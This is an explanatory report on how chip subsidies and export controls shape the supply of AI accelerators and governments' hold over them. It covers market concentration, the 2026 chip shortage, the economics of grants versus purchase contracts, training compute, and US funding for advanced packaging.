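# How chip industrial policy affects the supply of AI computing power and governments' ability to control it

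## How is an AI chip made, and what gives governments a hold over it?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models. It combines pieces of processor silicon, called logic dies, with stacks of fast memory in a single package. Data centres hold tens of thousands of these chips. The computing power they supply, called compute, is one of the main inputs to modern AI, alongside data, algorithms and skilled people. Most advanced AI chips come from a supply chain that depends on a few firms in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States.

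Governments are spending heavily to change where firms make chips. The grants, loans, tax credits, state shareholdings and tariffs they use for this purpose are called chip industrial policy. Some of these governments, above all the United States, also restrict who may buy the finished chips. Both efforts affect the same factories, and whether they help or hinder each other depends a good deal on who performs each step of production.

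### From design to server

Nvidia's newest AI chip in volume production is Rubin, which it sells as part of a larger system called Vera Rubin. Nvidia (2026) announced on 31 May that the system was ramping up to full production, and the company confirmed in its 17 November results that the system had shipped. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

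Nvidia is an American company that designs chips but owns no fabs (factories that make chips on silicon wafers). It sends the manufacturer files that specify where every transistor and wire should go. Each Rubin processor has 336 billion transistors, spread over two logic dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. Nvidia's engineers need specialised design software to produce the files, and three suppliers dominate that market.

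Fabs use lithography to turn those files into circuits on silicon. A scanner projects the circuit pattern onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive film. The fab then etches or deposits material according to the pattern, and repeats the cycle dozens of times to build up the layers. Leading-edge logic is the most advanced processor silicon in volume production, which in 2026 means roughly the 4, 3 and 2 nanometre generations. Its finest layers are made with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV scanners. The scanner also limits the size of a die, because it can expose only a field of about 26 by 33 millimetres at a time. Rubin's two dies are each about as big as that field allows, according to Wccftech's *Nvidia Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years*, so Nvidia could not have used one bigger die instead.

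The scanners that print Rubin are in the fabs of TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which makes the chip on its 3 nanometre process. The nanometre figure is a generation label and no longer matches the size of anything on the chip. TrendForce, relaying press reports, dates the start of Rubin's volume production to early 2026.

A processor this fast would spend much of its time waiting if it had to fetch data from ordinary memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) avoids this by stacking memory dies vertically, right beside the logic. A Rubin package has eight sites for stacks and 288 gigabytes of HBM4, the current generation, or 36 gigabytes a stack. If every stack has 12 layers, like those Samsung ships, one package contains 96 layers of memory for its two logic dies. Moon (2026), writing in the Korean business outlet The Investor, cites industry estimates that two South Korean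 firms supply most of the HBM4 for the Rubin launch, with SK hynix providing 60 to 70 percent and Samsung 25 to 30 percent. The American firm Micron supplies the rest.

Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and memory stacks into one working chip. TSMC's method, CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate), sets them side by side on a thin layer of very fine wiring and mounts that on a substrate, a small multilayer board that connects the chip to the rest of the server. Nvidia uses CoWoS, according to its *2026 Annual Report*. A Nvidia post on its Taiwanese partners also lists the less well-known companies SPIL, Kinsus, KYEC and Unimicron, which between them package and test chips and make substrates. Nvidia has begun paying for some of this capacity. During the 2026 chip shortage, it announced billion-dollar deals with six suppliers to expand substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts through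 2028 (Uko, 2026, *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*).

The last step, server assembly, involves more firms than the earlier ones. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, all Taiwanese, are among those that build the packages into racks. A standard Vera Rubin rack holds 72 Rubin processors, which together contain 144 large logic dies and 576 memory stacks. Nvidia says more than 350 factories in 30 countries are helping to ramp up production of the system, and it counts 150 partners in Taiwan alone. Production of racks, cables and cooling is dispersed, but the processor still depends on one maker of scanners, one maker of logic wafers and three makers of memory. The *2026 Annual Report* describes the supply chain as "mainly concentrated in Asia", with expansion under way in the United States and Latin America.

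### Putting a number on concentration

Economists have a standard measure for how few firms share a market, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). It is the sum of the squared percentage market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Four firms with equal market shares score 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly scores the maximum, 100² = 10,000. Squaring the shares makes large firms count for far more than small ones. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is often easier to interpret.

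Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper in economics, applied the index to the inputs of AI, from cloud services down to minerals. In advanced packaging, for example, TSMC has about 90 percent of the market, which gives a score of 90² = 8,100. Akimitsu leaves out the remaining 10 percent because nobody reports it firm by firm. This makes little difference here, since even if one rival held all of it, the score would rise by only 10² = 100.

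| Step | Leading share | HHI | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |

US competition authorities treat a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Cloud computing, which gets much of the public attention, scores below that, while memory, packaging and lithography score far above it. Production of some chipmaking minerals is as concentrated. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, which gives an index of 9,804.

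The figures come from published market shares. Akimitsu has put the data and code online, with values as of July 2026 and a label showing how directly each was observed. The quality of the data varies a lot. The gallium figure uses official US Geological Survey statistics, while the packaging and memory figures use estimates from the market trackers TrendForce and Counterpoint Research. Squaring the shares magnifies any error in those estimates. For example, if TSMC's true share were 80 percent, the packaging score would be 6,400. The cloud figure uses revenue as a stand-in for installed computing capacity.

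The scores also depend on how each market is defined. Lithography scores 10,000 because the paper defines the market as EUV scanners, which only ASML makes. CoWoS is TSMC's own process, so the packaging score depends on how many rival methods one counts as substitutes. Akimitsu defends these definitions by arguing that each market covers a single step that a chipmaker cannot easily work around. That is reasonable for the next year or two but less so over ten. The paper gives no index for making leading-edge logic wafers, probably the most discussed step in the chain. It gives only Taiwan's share, 92 percent, and that figure goes back to a 2021 report, before TSMC began production in Arizona.

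For a government, concentration by country may also be a more useful measure than concentration by firm. Market shares of 57, 22 and 21 percent reproduce the memory score exactly, but two of the three companies are South Korean, and combining their shares gives a country-level index of roughly 6,600. Supply for the Rubin launch also looks more concentrated than the market as a whole. If SK hynix has 65 percent, Samsung 27 and Micron 8, which fits the estimates Moon cites, the firm-level index would be about 5,000.

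Akimitsu argues that for many inputs to AI hardware, the danger of concentrated supply is that it could be cut off, rather than that sellers can charge high prices. Gallium, for example, is a negligible part of the cost of a chip. If it made up 0.1 percent of the cost, a 10 percent rise in its price would add only 0.01 percent to the cost of the chip, but the chip cannot be made without it. The argument suits minerals better than memory, which is expensive and, according to a Morgan Stanley estimate that Moon cites, makes up a much larger share of a Rubin rack's cost than of its predecessor's.

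A chokepoint is a production step with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can stop everything downstream. Competition law offers little help with chokepoints. American officials can block a merger between two cloud companies, but they cannot create a competitor to ASML or review the ownership of a Chinese gallium refinery. Akimitsu concludes that the tools that can affect chokepoints are export controls, industrial policy and the search for other suppliers.

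### Why compute is easier to govern than other inputs

Governments can gain a hold over AI through its hardware partly because the hardware's supply chain is concentrated. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case that they can. It argues that compute is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and produced by a concentrated supply chain, and that data, algorithms and talent lack these properties or have them to a lesser degree.

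Large clusters of AI chips are detectable because of their size. An eight-chip server of Nvidia's older H100 generation draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 such chips needs about 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. That takes a large building, a power connection and permits, and satellites can see most of it. An operator could still hide the machines underground or inside another industrial site, and developers may learn to spread training over many smaller locations. Finding a data centre also reveals little about which models run in it, so governments need someone with access to report that.

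Whoever physically holds a chip can keep others from using it, because they can unplug it and because two users cannot use the same processing capacity at once. By contrast, once algorithms and data are public, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Quantifiability means that officials can count chips, measure their performance and so write numerical rules. American export controls on China use such rules, which the *2026 Annual Report* says refer to a chip's total processing performance, its performance density and the bandwidth of its memory and its connections to other chips. However, engineers can design chips to stay within such limits. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, complied with earlier limits, but in April 2025 the US government extended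 the licence requirement to it and to any chip with similar bandwidth. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it no longer had customers for.

The concentrated supply chain reinforces the other three properties. With one maker of EUV scanners and one dominant maker of advanced logic, a regulator has few firms to deal with, and a buyer who loses access has few alternatives. New suppliers take a long time to appear. EUV machines, for example, took decades and billions of dollars to develop. The hold is still imperfect. Sastry and colleagues note that some analysts think older equipment could produce high-end chips at a considerable loss of efficiency, and that denying chips to a rival strengthens its incentive to make its own.

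These properties make compute controls possible. These are rules on who may buy, hold or use AI chips, and they include export licences, reporting duties and required chip features. Sastry and colleagues argue that a government can govern compute to see who is building powerful AI, to steer computing power towards some users and away from others, and to help enforce rules that developers would otherwise break. A government's controls can also apply outside its borders. For example, the United States' foreign direct product rule extends its export controls to goods made abroad with American technology or tools.

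Three of the four properties belong to the hardware. If every fab in Taiwan moved to Texas or Saxony, AI chips would still need large amounts of power, and officials could still count them. The fourth, concentration, describes the industry at a particular time. Sastry and colleagues say it could change, and governments are using industrial policy to try to change it.

### The tools, and three effects to keep apart

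Governments have five main instruments for moving chip production: grants, loans, tax credits, share purchases and tariffs. In November 2024 the US Commerce Department awarded TSMC a grant of up to $6.6 billion towards its factories in Arizona, and the same agreement offered up to $5 billion in loans. Tax credits go to any firm that qualifies, without a negotiation over each project. In July 2025 Congress raised the American credit for investment in chip factories from 25 to 35 percent. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about a tenth in Intel. Tariffs make imports more expensive, though the US tariff on some Nvidia chips works as a tax on exports to China. The licence that lets Nvidia sell small numbers of its H200 chips to China requires an inspection in the United States first, and the chips incur a 25 percent tariff when they enter the country, according to the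 *2026 Annual Report*.

Such measures can affect AI in three ways. First, they can affect security of supply, which is whether AI hardware keeps arriving when a war, an earthquake or a foreign export ban stops production somewhere. Second, they can change how fast the world's stock of compute grows. Subsidies may speed this growth by adding factories, or slow it if they draw scarce engineers and machines to slower and costlier sites. Third, they can affect governance leverage, which is a government's practical ability to enforce compute controls at home or abroad.

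A policy can improve one of these and damage another. Suppose a third country subsidises a rival packaging firm until it has 40 percent of the market and TSMC has 60. The index for packaging falls from 8,100 to 60² + 40² = 5,200. If a disaster then stopped TSMC's lines, 40 percent of the world's capacity would survive, up from 10 percent before the subsidy. This makes supply safer, but American officials who want packagers to refuse work for a blacklisted customer now need the cooperation of a second company and a second government, and that government may have paid for the factory to win such customers. If the same subsidy had built the plant in the United States, American leverage might well have grown.

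Export controls can also make the supply chain less resilient. Nvidia says in its *2026 Annual Report* that it is trying to make its Asian supply chain more resilient, but that export controls could limit where else it can manufacture. Nvidia is not a neutral source, because it has lost most of its Chinese business to those controls. But its claim is plausible, since a rule that keeps advanced technology out of a country can also stop a company from building a backup factory there.

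## What limits the supply of AI chips, and how far does that limit AI training?

In 2026, AI companies tried to buy more chips than the supply chain could make. A subsidy can relieve such a shortage only if it expands the production step that limits output, and that step has changed since the AI boom began in late 2022. Extra chips also do not turn directly into larger training runs, because AI companies need chips for research and for serving customers.

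### Output equals the smallest input

A surplus of logic dies cannot make up for a lack of HBM stacks or packaging capacity, so the output of AI chips equals the smallest number that any one of the three allows. If the industry made only Rubin, with its two dies and eight stacks:

chips = min(logic dies ÷ 2, HBM stacks ÷ 8, packaging slots)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that in one quarter fabs make 2 million good logic dies, memory makers supply 8.8 million stacks, and packaging lines can handle 1.5 million chips. If each chip needs two dies and eight stacks, there is enough logic for 1 million chips and enough memory for 1.1 million, so output is 1 million.

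| Case | Chips possible from logic | From HBM | From packaging | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 1.0 million | 1.1 million | 1.5 million | 1.0 million |
| Subsidy adds a third to packaging | 1.0 million | 1.1 million | 2.0 million | 1.0 million |
| Subsidy adds a fifth to logic | 1.2 million | 1.1 million | 1.5 million | 1.1 million |

The packaging subsidy pays for machines that sit idle. The logic subsidy goes to the right step, but memory then becomes the bottleneck, so half of the new dies have no memory. Power adds a fourth term to the formula, the number of chips that data centres can run.

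Real supply chains are more flexible than this. Designers can put less memory on a chip, and AI companies can outbid phone makers for wafers. The steps also affect one another. A company that expects to run short of power will order fewer chips, so chipmakers see less demand than there really is. Still, over a year or so, spending money on a step with spare capacity adds very little to supply. Over longer periods, the spare capacity may become useful as other steps catch up. Because a factory takes years to build, a government has to guess which step will limit supply most when the factory opens, and it may not be the one that limits supply most today.

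### How the tightest step moved

The fullest account of the shortage is *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (May 2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It identifies packaging as a binding limit in 2023, when TSMC had too little CoWoS capacity. TSMC then expanded that capacity considerably, and in 2024 and 2025 the most common limit was electric power for data centres. By 2026 chips were the limit again, this time because logic wafers and memory were in short supply.

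Logic and memory became tight later because AI at first used only a small share of the output of two very large industries. Smartphones used much more of the advanced logic supply than AI chips did, and computer memory (DRAM) was a big market long before the AI boom. AI companies could get more of both by outbidding other buyers. But every year, production of AI compute was more than tripling and the combined bandwidth of the world's HBM was growing more than fourfold. By 2026, AI accounted for most DRAM demand, and AI chip production was running up against the total capacity of some TSMC production lines. HBM made the memory shortage worse because it takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM.

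AI chips were moving from 4 nanometres to TSMC's 3 nanometre lines in late 2025 and 2026, before most high-end phone and PC processors had left for 2 nanometres, according to TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026). This overlap added to the pressure on the 3 nanometre lines. Samsung and Intel were behind TSMC at this generation, and customers could not easily have switched to them anyway, because designers settle most chip designs one to three years ahead.

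On average, the industry's bottleneck moved from packaging to power to wafers, but individual companies faced different limits. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, named chips as the bottleneck in February 2026, and its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, named memory in March. Google was reportedly short of packaging capacity, which led analysts to cut their forecast of its 2026 production from 4 million chips to 3 million.

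Analysts also disagree about how much the packaging shortage has eased. CNAS quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which called CoWoS "tight but easing", whereas TrendForce wrote in April that CoWoS had been in short supply continuously since 2023 and would begin to ease only slightly by 2027. Both could be right if several production steps were almost equally tight, because expanding any one of them would then add only a little output before another became the limit.

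### How strong is the evidence of a shortage?

TSMC's 3 nanometre lines ran at around 70 percent of capacity in early 2025. CNAS reports that they have run near or above 100 percent since late 2025, partly because TSMC has delayed maintenance. Customers have reportedly booked its 2 nanometre capacity through 2028, and they had booked all the capacity of the planned fourth fab in Arizona before construction began. In November 2025 TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said demand for advanced capacity was about three times what the company could produce.

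CNAS also collects more than a dozen statements from executives, almost all of whom say demand exceeds supply. These statements deserve some skepticism because an AI company looks better to investors if a lack of chips is the only thing holding it back, and a chipmaker benefits when customers expect scarcity.

Prices are better evidence, because buyers have to pay them. Renting a chip normally gets cheaper as better ones arrive, yet renting one of Nvidia's older H100s cost more in spring 2026 than in earlier years. An index for the newer B200 rose from about $4.40 an hour in January to more than $5.04 in mid-March. Some prices for DRAM, a type of memory chip, rose by over 600 percent during 2025. Rental prices also cover electricity and data-centre space, so they cannot show which part of the supply chain is causing the shortage.

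CNAS expected supply to stay tight at least until the end of 2026, and it has. In June, TSMC's 3 nanometre output reached as many as 175,000 wafers a month, still short of AI demand (Sohail, 2026, *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers*). In September, supply-chain sources said the company's 3 nanometre, 2 nanometre and CoWoS capacity were all still short (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). Broadcom, which designs Google's AI chips, needed more wafers in early December and also named optical parts and circuit boards as limits (EconoTimes, *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity*).

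The later reports add a cause that gets little attention in the CNAS study, a shortage of chipmaking equipment. Wei said in June that TSMC could not get enough equipment for advanced chips, and that the toolmakers blamed their own parts suppliers (Wang, 2026, in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). TSMC's forecast of the tools it would buy nearly doubled within six months, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026), a translated summary of a Taiwanese report. The company was then building 13 fabs in Taiwan and five or six abroad. In December, Wei publicly blamed tool shortages for the lack of wafers in front of the heads of ASML, Lam Research and Applied Materials (Shilov, 2026, in *Remember his face*).

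A fab's output is also limited by its scarcest input. If a fab has clean rooms but no lithography scanners, another grant for buildings won't increase the number of wafers it makes. If a subsidised fab gets its scanners early, a fab elsewhere may have to wait longer for its own.

### Why producers built too little

Spending on AI chips surged soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in both 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. A new fab takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer, so those decisions largely determined how much the industry could produce in 2026.

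CNAS traces the caution partly to the pandemic. Carmakers cancelled chip orders in 2020 because they expected a slump. When sales recovered, chipmakers had already given the capacity to other customers, and the shortage cost the car industry an estimated $210 billion in revenue in 2021. Buyers then protected themselves by ordering the same chips twice. Chipmakers expanded to meet those orders, and had excess capacity and heavy losses when real demand turned out to be smaller.

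During a shortage, order books can overstate demand because customers who expect rationing order more than they need. If three customers each need 100 wafers but expect to get half of what they request, each will order 200. The seller sees orders for 600 wafers, but will sell only 300 if it builds enough to fill them. Some of the threefold excess demand that Wei described could come from such over-ordering, although the rise in rental prices suggests that much of it is real.

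High memory prices have many times drawn investment into new fabs, which then opened together and made prices collapse. These busts have reduced the industry from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three today. Memory makers were losing money in 2023 and 2024, when they would have had to start building fabs to add capacity by 2026.

TSMC had no such losses, but Wei admitted in January 2026 that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and said that careless investment would be a disaster for the company. TSMC has also kept capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices, in case AI demand disappears. Its rivals did not fill the gap. Samsung missed the expansion and Intel postponed its own, according to Rißka's article *TSMC, Samsung und Intel* on the German site ComputerBase.

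This caution was reasonable for chipmakers. A chipmaker that builds too little capacity loses some sales but can charge more for the rest, while one that builds too much may go bankrupt. Much of the harm from building too little falls on AI companies, which don't decide how much capacity chipmakers build.

### What a grant changes, and what a purchase contract changes

A hypothetical fab costs $20 billion and earns $30 billion over its life if AI demand lasts, or $5 billion if demand collapses. The producer breaks even on average if the chance of lasting demand is (20 − 5) ÷ (30 − 5) = 60 percent, and it will not build if it thinks the chance is lower.

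A government grant of $2.5 billion cuts the producer's cost to $17.5 billion and the required chance to 50 percent. Customers can lower the required chance by the same amount with a long-term purchase contract. If their commitments raise the producer's earnings in a collapse from $5 billion to $10 billion, the required chance is (20 − 10) ÷ (30 − 10), or 50 percent.

At those odds, the two measures cost the same on average, since the customers lose $5 billion half of the time. But taxpayers pay for the grant whether or not the boom lasts, while the contract costs its buyers extra only in a collapse. A producer that mainly fears ruin should prefer the contract, because it provides money in a collapse, when the producer needs it most. Unlike a grant, a contract with a deposit or a penalty also discourages false orders.

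Neither measure changes much for a producer that is already confident of demand. If TSMC puts the chance of lasting demand at 80 percent, it will build the fab without help, and a grant that requires building in the United States affects only the fab's location. By 2026 producers seemed more confident. TSMC announced capital spending of up to $56 billion for the year, and press reports put planned spending by Asia's chipmakers at $136 billion, a quarter more than in 2025. Public money would probably have had more effect on total capacity in 2023, when producers were cutting back.

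In the short run, contracts allocate existing output without adding to it. Nvidia noticed early that supply was tightening and booked wafers, packaging, memory and the special glass cloth used in substrates, according to TrendForce. Google secured some components late and ran short of materials. Over several years, such commitments can pay for new plants, as Nvidia's deals with its six suppliers are meant to do.

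A contract also protects a chipmaker only if the buyer can pay. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has signed about $800 billion in chip contracts. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's compute costs rose to 58 percent of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and that Broadcom was backstopping a $63 billion chip deal. Such a backstop leaves some of the risk with a supplier. If AI revenue fell short of expectations across the industry, many buyers would struggle to pay at once, and the contracts could protect chipmakers much less than they had hoped. A government guarantee would be safer for chipmakers, but it would move that risk to taxpayers.

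### From chips to training runs

Researchers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. Take a run of 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that, 100,000 of these chips need about 29 days:

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 million seconds

That is a small part of the world's stock of AI chips. By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 16 million were in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million and Anthropic probably more than 1 million. Anthropic could therefore have done the run in a month with about a tenth of its chips.

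Training competes with other uses, though. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving customers, a split of roughly 60 to 40, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending. The serving figure is inferred from reports of $4.5 billion in revenue and a 40 percent gross margin, which leaves 60 percent of revenue as the cost of serving. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's compute bill was $8.9 billion. Most of this went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to estimates Downing takes from the company's filing for its stock market listing.

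When chips are scarce, a company has to take them from one use to expand another. CNAS lists the options: stricter usage limits, higher prices, less research, smaller models or a worse product. In March 2026, Anthropic chose stricter limits at peak hours. Scarcity can also keep models small even when a company has enough chips to train a bigger one, because a bigger model usually needs more computing power for each answer.

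Some new evidence suggests that the size of training runs has mattered less than outsiders assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), uses company data to report that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. Kaplan adds that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have usually been too high.

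This figure comes from Anthropic itself, and AI companies normally keep such numbers secret. It may be low for the industry, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to co-founder Sam McCandlish in IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. The claim also covers only "most" models, and a reply in that discussion points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

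Even so, Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments on chips, and they test many ideas for each one that ends up in a finished model. The final training run includes only part of this computing. AI systems now also do some of the research. In one week of July 2026, that research used about 12 percent of Anthropic's research and development compute, according to the company's estimate in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

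A chip shortage can therefore slow AI both by limiting the size of the largest training run and by limiting the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Suppose better algorithms make training five times as efficient over a year and the largest run doubles in size, for a combined gain of 5 × 2 = 10. If a shortage keeps the run at its old size, the gain is still 5. If it also cuts experiments so much that efficiency only triples, the gain falls to 3. The effect on experiments could be the larger one, but its size is very uncertain because nobody outside the companies can see how many experiments a shortage prevents.

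The leading developers can also avoid the shortage for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. The five with the most compute, including Google's and Meta's AI labs, probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The world's stock tripled that year, while OpenAI's grew about fourfold. Epoch AI calculates that if two companies start with 20 percent of the total and grow a third faster than the world, they reach 40 percent in two and a half years and about 80 percent within five. After that, their growth depends on chip production. Until then, the shortage affects academics, smaller companies and other industries most.

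Spending figures suggest that this continued in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and its spending was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Some of that growth reflects higher prices, so the number of chips probably grew more slowly than spending.

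How developers divide compute among uses affects what governments should count. McCandlish warns that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss some capable models, and since June Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. Even the lower threshold covers only individual training runs. Anthropic has also begun to report how it divides its compute, which it calls "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). A regulator that tracked total chips and their uses would notice a large research programme even if all the programme's models stayed below the threshold.

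## Why did subsidies turn toward advanced packaging, and what have they bought?

TSMC has made 4 nanometre chips in volume in Arizona since late 2024, but many of them still go to Taiwan for packaging before they can be used in a server. The first large American subsidies paid mainly for fabs, which produce wafers of bare dies. Packaging those dies limited AI chip production more than any other step in 2023, and TSMC does most of that work in Taiwan. US officials have since put more money into packaging, although less than the headlines suggest. At the end of 2026, TSMC and the American packaging contractor Amkor were still building the Arizona plants that could remove the need to send chips to Taiwan.

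### How CoWoS works

Each stack of HBM4 exchanges data with the processor over 2,048 lines, so a chip with eight stacks needs 16,384 lines. A circuit board has no room for that many wires between adjacent parts. In the original form of CoWoS, TSMC therefore places the dies on an interposer, a piece of silicon that contains wiring but no transistors. A fab prints this wiring with lithography, which makes it much finer than the wiring on a board.

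The first stage is called chip-on-wafer. TSMC starts with a wafer of interposers, with copper-filled holes running down into the silicon. Machines attach tested logic dies and memory stacks to the wafer with tiny solder bumps. They fill the gaps with resin, then grind down the back of the wafer until the copper shows through. A saw cuts the wafer into modules, each with its own logic and memory.

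In the on-substrate stage, the packager mounts each module on a substrate, which spreads the module's dense connections far enough apart to match a server's circuit board. The packager then adds a lid to carry heat away and tests the finished chip. Newer versions of CoWoS replace the single large interposer with small silicon bridges set in a layer of other material, but keep the same two stages.

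CoWoS capacity is hard to expand partly because the packages keep growing. The largest die a scanner can print covers 858 square millimetres. TSMC says it is the only company producing packages five times that size and is working on versions nine and 14 times that size, according to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* (2026), a summary of its third-quarter call. By area alone, a standard wafer of about 70,700 square millimetres has room for 16 packages at the current size, nine at the next and five at the largest. Fewer fit in practice because rectangular packages leave unused space at the wafer's round edge. A packaging line that handles the same number of wafers each month would therefore finish far fewer packages as they grow. TSMC is developing a successor, CoPoS, that uses rectangular panels instead of round wafers.

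Mistakes are also expensive, because one bad joint can ruin all ten dies and memory stacks in a Rubin package. As a hypothetical example, if each part attaches successfully 99.9 percent of the time, about 99 percent of packages survive (0.999¹⁰). If each part attaches successfully 99 percent of the time, only about 90 percent survive (0.99¹⁰). A chip designer would therefore hesitate to give scarce memory and expensive dies to a packager without a long record.

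### Why dies from Arizona go to Taiwan

When TSMC's first fab in Phoenix opened, the site had no line for CoWoS, an advanced packaging process. Nvidia's 4 nanometre chips went into production there in January 2025, and TrendForce relayed reports that they had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging because the capacity Amkor planned in Arizona was not ready. In April 2026, Nellis and Cherney of Reuters reported that many of the chips Apple and Nvidia bought from the Arizona fab still went to Taiwan for packaging.

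Flying dies from Phoenix to Taiwan for packaging makes commercial sense. A die is light and valuable, so the flight adds little to its cost. Taiwanese plants, whose engineers have years of practice, package the die with memory from South Korea and substrates from nearby suppliers. But an AI chip with a logic die from Phoenix still needs packaging capacity in Taiwan, so a new American fab adds nothing to the supply of finished AI chips while that capacity is full.

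### Where the public money went

Christopher Cytera, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), puts the budget of the CHIPS Act of 2022, the main American law on semiconductor subsidies, at $59 billion. He says two-thirds went to grants and loan guarantees for chip factories. Packaging got a small part of the manufacturing money. In December 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce awarded Amkor up to $407 million towards a packaging plant in Peoria, near Phoenix (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces CHIPS Incentives Award with Amkor Technology*). That was about 1.2 percent of the more than $33 billion in incentives the department had awarded by then. TSMC's grant for its Arizona fabs was 16 times as large.

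That share somewhat understates the early support for packaging. Intel's much larger award included money for packaging in New Mexico, and SK hynix received an award for a memory packaging plant in Indiana. In January 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce also finalised $1.4 billion in packaging awards from a separate research budget, including $300 million for Absolics, Applied Materials and Arizona State University to work on substrates and materials.

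The awards Cytera describes as a pivot came on 29 July 2026, when the department signed letters of intent with seven companies. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies* gives the purpose of each:

| Company | Up to | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | $300 million | Optical data links built into the processor's package |
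| Kepler | $245 million | A new type of stacked memory for AI |
| Multibeam | $140 million | Packaging technology to stack and connect chips |
| Extropic | $75 million | Low-energy processors that compute with random thermal noise |
| Thintronics | $50 million | Insulating material for packages and chip wiring |
| OBSIDIA | $34 million | Detection of counterfeit or malicious components |
| Aeluma | $30 million | Base material for the lasers and light detectors in optical links |

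Only Multibeam's and Thintronics's projects are packaging in the narrow sense. Together they could receive $190 million, or 22 percent of the $874 million total. Adding GlobalFoundries's optical links, which go inside the package, raises the share to 56 percent. All seven awards fund research and development, and none funds a plant to package AI chips in volume. GlobalFoundries expects to have its technology ready two to three years sooner, which could help a future generation of chips but does little for the current shortage.

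Cytera welcomes the change, arguing that the United States cannot make everything itself and should build strength at a few bottlenecks and rely on allies for the rest. This is a reasonable aim for a small budget, but some of the chosen technologies, such as Extropic's processors and Kepler's memory, may never reach the market. Cytera also says the funding avoids permanent state ownership, although the department will take a minority, non-controlling stake in each company as a condition of payment. The department must still complete its checks before making final awards.

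### The state of the American plants

Press reports have put the opening of TSMC's first packaging plant in Arizona between late 2027 and 2029. In August 2025, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Fast-Tracks U.S. Packaging Plants for 2H26 Construction, 2028 Production* (2025) described a reported plan for two plants. The first would do the chip-on-wafer stage and stack dies directly on one another, while the second would use CoPoS. According to TrendForce, by December 2025 TSMC reportedly thought a new site outside its campus would take too long and was expected to use land it had set aside for a fab.

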